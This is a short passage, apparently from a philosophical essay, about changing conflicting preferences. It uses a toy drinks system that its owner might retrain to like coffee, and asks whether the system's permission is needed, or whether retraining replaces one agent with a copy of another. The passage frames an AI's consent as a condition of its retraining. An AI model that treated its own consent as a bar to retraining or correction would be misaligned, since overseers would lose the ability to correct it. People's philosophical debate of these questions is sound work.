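We could also try to change conflicting preferences. Jacobs quotes John Harsanyi, who argued in 1954 that a community has to decide how much to spend on satisfying people's existing wants and how much on changing them. If the drinks system's owner runs out of tea and can buy only coffee, the system has to drink water at night, which is worth 1 to it. The owner could retrain it to like coffee as much at night as it does by day, so that it would get 2 instead. If there is one agent, it has acquired a taste, as people often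 do, and the owner could reasonably ask its permission at noon. If Night is a separate agent, the owner has replaced it with a copy of Day, so Day's permission isn't enough.
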